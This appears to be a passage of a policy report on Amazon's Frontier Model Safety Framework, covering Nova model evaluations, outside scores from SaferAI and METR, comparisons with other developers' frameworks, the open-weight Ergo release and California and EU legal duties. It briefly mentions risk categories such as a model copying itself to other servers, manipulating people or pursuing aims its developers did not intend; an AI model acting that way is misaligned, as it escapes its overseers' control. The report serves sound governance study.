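The launch report also left out Nemesys's "necessary but not sufficient" finding. Amazon wrote only that Premier was below the CBRN threshold and that its deployment "does not pose an elevated security risk". Both statements could be true, but customers couldn't tell from the report that Premier had one of the abilities needed to cross the threshold. Amazon doesn't date Nemesys's analysis, so Nemesys may have finished it after the launch. The launch report also described tests that the July paper doesn't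 cover, including scenarios of attacks on nuclear facilities, but again gave no results.

Between the two launches, Amazon told the OECD in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 31 October, that its current practice included the testing promised in the Framework, including "maximal capability assessments". It cited the Premier paper as its example of a detailed public evaluation and said that it updated its technical reports and model cards with each release.

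The wiki page *Nova (Amazon)* on systems-analysis.ru dates the Nova 2 technical report to 2 December 2025, when Lite was generally available and Pro and Omni were in preview. Amazon wrote there that the models were below all three thresholds, but again gave no scores from the threshold tests. It also did not mention the radiological uplift that it would disclose in January.

Amazon also wrote that its CBRN assessments were continuing, although its policy requires evaluation before deployment and customers could already use Lite. The remaining work may have concerned Pro or Omni, or Amazon may have had enough evidence to release Lite but wanted more. Amazon didn't explain, and the January paper doesn't cover whether the extra radiological safeguards were in place at launch.

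Pro was the most capable model in the family, and Amazon said it had tested Pro in as much detail as Lite, with help from Nemesys and METR. Amazon does not seem to have published a separate paper on Pro or Omni. It had promised to publish reports on later Nova models as they became generally available, so the promise would not cover a model that never left preview. Amazon also treated the Lite evaluation as "indicative" of the risks of Nova Act, a browser automation product that runs on a custom version of Lite.

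In July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun winding down most of its main Nova models, including Premier and Omni, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*. AWS's documentation page *Nova Premier* gives 14 September 2026 as the end date for Premier.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for software development and business agents, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Ergo has open weights, so developers can download it, modify it and run it on their own computers, where any filters on Amazon's servers would not apply. To judge the risk of releasing it, Amazon would therefore need to know what Ergo can do without those filters, including after someone has tried to train away its refusals.

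## Outside assessments, peer frameworks and legal duties, 2025 to late 2026

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed outside assessment of the Framework. It scored the policies of twelve companies. Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and Amazon got the median score of 18%.

### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares each company's published policy with 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and selects the dangers it plans for. Risk analysis covers how much danger the company will accept and how it would measure that danger. Risk treatment covers the protections,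 and governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Ideally, a company would set two measurable conditions for each risk. For example, if novices using a model can complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory task, then its filters must stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get that help. The company would also explain why 99 was enough. Amazon's Framework has the same if-then structure but no numbers. Its condition is "material uplift", and its requirement is "appropriate" safeguards.

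| Dimension | Amazon | Median of the twelve | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 21% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would get only about half marks, but that is almost three times Amazon's score.

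Amazon did worst on risk identification, partly because it gives no reasons for leaving out some risks. Some other companies test whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, or copy itself to other servers and pay for its own upkeep. Amazon may have had good reasons to leave these out in early 2025. Most of the twelve companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

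Amazon lost marks on risk analysis for having one threshold per domain and no stated risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it would accept. These problems are common across the industry. No company reached 25% on risk tolerance, and combining the best practices of all the companies would score only 28% on risk analysis as a whole. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing AI risk.

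Amazon therefore has less excuse for its score of 21% on governance. The Framework gives internal auditors no role in checking whether staff follow it, although a company of Amazon's size already has auditors for its accounts. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on this measure. Only Anthropic described a position resembling a chief risk officer.

Amazon was strongest on the details of its procedures, scoring 74% for security measures, the highest of the twelve, and 75% for its go/no-go protocol for releases. The security score reflects how much Amazon discloses about its controls, most of which are general protections for its cloud business. The go/no-go score is also generous by the standard of independence, since everyone involved in the decision works for Amazon.

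SaferAI graded documents, so a company could get credit for a promise it ignored. Amazon, by contrast, got no credit for the outside reviews of its Nova tests that it obtained from METR and Nemesys, because it doesn't commit to such reviews in the Framework. The score is therefore a poor guide to Amazon's actual practice, but it is a fair measure of the policy, because Amazon could stop commissioning reviews at any time without breaking a commitment.

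The benchmark is also aspirational. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They took their standard from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was partly grading companies against its own idea of good practice. Scoring 65 criteria also involves a lot of judgement, so a gap of one or two points between companies probably means nothing. But the study gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check them.

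### METR's comparison

The Framework looks better in the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of the same twelve companies. METR looked for nine elements that such policies have in common and found eight in Amazon's, which lacked only a set of conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine.

METR's count of eight out of nine and SaferAI's score of 18% can both be right, because SaferAI asked for far more detail. METR recorded only whether a policy addressed a subject, so Amazon's brief promise to find the "outer bounds" of a model's abilities counted as much as OpenAI's fuller account of its testing. METR's list is useful for spotting a missing promise, but it doesn't rank companies and wasn't meant to.

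METR proposed the idea of these policies, advised Amazon on its draft, reviewed Amazon's tests of two Nova models and then compared Amazon's policy with those of its competitors. Because it helped with the policy, METR may be inclined to think well of it. This is a small concern for the comparison, which consists largely of quotations that anyone can check, and METR did record Amazon's most important omission. It is a bigger concern for the Nova reviews, which required METR to exercise judgement, partly using information that Amazon has never published.

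Few other groups have examined Amazon as closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* described the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth". It credited five companies, not including Amazon, with publishing or updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Earlier editions of the index didn't grade Amazon, so its absence isn't necessarily a criticism.

### Amazon and four competitors

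The table below compares the versions METR used in December 2025. The third column describes what help with weapons each company's thresholds cover.

| Company | Risk domains | Levels for CBRN weapons | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI R&D | One: help for non-experts | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI R&D | Two: help for people with basic technical training, and help for state weapons programmes | Yes, but Anthropic weakened them in 2026 |
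| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Two: help for novices with known threats, and help for experts with new ones (or a model that can do all the work itself) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, harmful manipulation, machine learning R&D, misalignment | One: help for attackers with low to medium resources | Yes |
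| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Four, from low to critical | Yes |

Amazon covers much the same domains as most of these companies. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

Google DeepMind also has only one level for CBRN weapons, so Amazon's single level is less unusual than SaferAI's criticism might suggest. How high the level is matters more. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone of medium skill, such as a science graduate. It reserves "critical" for more serious cases, including a model that makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver. Amazon's threshold is closest to that last case. A model could therefore reach "high", Microsoft's second-highest level, and still be below Amazon's threshold,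 where the Framework requires no additional protection.

An intermediate level could also have obliged Amazon to strengthen Nova 2.0 Lite's filters after the radiological study, a step that it took voluntarily.

Some differences have narrowed because competitors relaxed their promises. Anthropic's CBRN threshold used to cover help with creating, obtaining or deploying a weapon. By version 2.2, the model had to help someone create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it, which is closer to Amazon's more demanding test. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has urged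 Anthropic to reverse course.

This makes Amazon's refusal to promise a halt look less unusual than it did in early 2025, though it doesn't make the refusal any safer. Anthropic's change shows that a company can drop a strong voluntary promise when it becomes burdensome. A company that never made such a promise at least hasn't misled anyone into relying on one.

Competitors also do more to address models that are unavailable outside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Amazon's Framework would require tighter security for such a model, but it has no equivalent of Google DeepMind's review of internal use.

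None of the companies has handed the final decision to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Amazon names the senior people who must see an alarming result, but not which member of its leadership makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. Amazon promises outside red teaming, but not an audit of whether it has followed its own policy.

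### Changes to the Framework since February 2025

Amazon's original *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes the policy as a "living document". There are signs that Amazon has changed the policy, or at least how the company applies it, but it does not seem to have publicised a revised text.

In its October 2025 report to the OECD, Amazon mentioned working with partners on threat modelling and "updated Critical Capability Thresholds". Three months later, Krishna and colleagues still evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite against the original three. If Amazon had revised the thresholds by then, its published tests weren't yet using the new ones.

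Amazon's Ergo model is the clearest sign of change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that in July 2026 Amazon was retiring most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). According to the announcement, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, specialist firms helped test the model under the Framework in four areas: cyber operations, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

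The last two areas aren't in the February 2025 text, and automated AI research is missing from the list. The four areas match the risk categories in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Amazon most likely revised its policy, or at least its testing, to fit European rules. It may have moved automated research into "loss of control". The announcement introduces the list with "including", so Amazon may instead have tested automated research separately.

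Without the text, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo. The original Framework has no threshold for loss of control or manipulation. Stelling and colleagues had warned, about other companies' policies, that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker promise unless the company explains its changes. Dropping the threshold for automated research would weaken Amazon's promise, while adding two new domains with clear thresholds would strengthen it.

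Amazon doesn't say in the announcement whether Ergo was below the thresholds either. It refers readers to a service card and an "upcoming" safety report. A late report matters more for Ergo than for a model that runs only on Amazon's servers. If a reader finds a serious problem, Amazon can restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded. Amazon tells customers who run or modify Ergo on their own machines that they are responsible for safeguarding it, but this doesn't protect against a customer with bad intentions.

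Amazon has changed its public position less than its tests. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported a more measured pace of AI development, after Anthropic's chief executive called for one. Amazon told Reuters that companies should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", but didn't call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. Amazon promises essentially the same thing in the Framework, which restricts releases but not development.

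Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, went a little further in November. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reported that he thought acting responsibly might include halting production of new models, even if competitors continued. He also wrote that trust "isn't built by making promises about our intentions" and that companies should build systems whose outcomes they can control. He has a point, but outsiders can't inspect most of Amazon's engineering, so they need published commitments and test results to know whether the controls work.

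### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can turn a voluntary safety policy into a legal obligation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use an extraordinary amount of computing power, which the law defines as more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

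Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but it is unclear whether it meets the computing test. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or part of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Ergo would therefore have needed roughly 300 trillion tokens to reach California's limit, while developers of other large open models have reported using tens of trillions. Ergo alone probably doesn't bring Amazon under the full law, but further training after the main run also counts towards the total, and Amazon may have another model that used more computing.

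If the law does apply, Amazon must publish a framework and comply with it. The National Law Review lists subjects the framework must cover, including the use of outside evaluators and the company's internal use of its frontier models. Amazon must also review the framework every year, update it within 30 days of a material change, and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The February 2025 text would probably not be enough by itself, because it contains so little about internal use.

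California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, a trivial amount for Amazon. A public finding that the company had broken a safety promise might hurt it more. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and Amazon's wording would make a case difficult. If California accused Amazon of releasing a model that gave novices "material" help with a weapon, the company could reply that the help was real but not material, and the Framework doesn't define the term, so the state couldn't use it to prove otherwise. Amazon's promise to have two people approve every code change would be much easier to enforce.

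This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. California limits the vagueness by specifying subjects that a framework must address, but it lets the developer set the thresholds. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad. It would help if the state pressed developers to say how they measure the terms on which their promises depend.

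The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ergo would reach that threshold if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so it plausibly falls under these rules. Amazon has signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

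The Code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one higher than the model has reached. Amazon's original thresholds meet the second condition only until a model crosses one, when Amazon would have no higher level in that domain and would need to write another. "Material uplift" is also hard to call measurable. To meet the Code, a framework would need to improve on the February 2025 text on both points.

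The public might never see it, however. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Amazon could have given European officials a more detailed policy than the one on its website. That would explain the new areas in the Ergo tests, and regulators could then hold Amazon to standards its customers can't read.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that resembled what companies already did. The federal government wants a national law that would override these state laws, and Congress could then decide whether a company must still keep the promises in its own framework.
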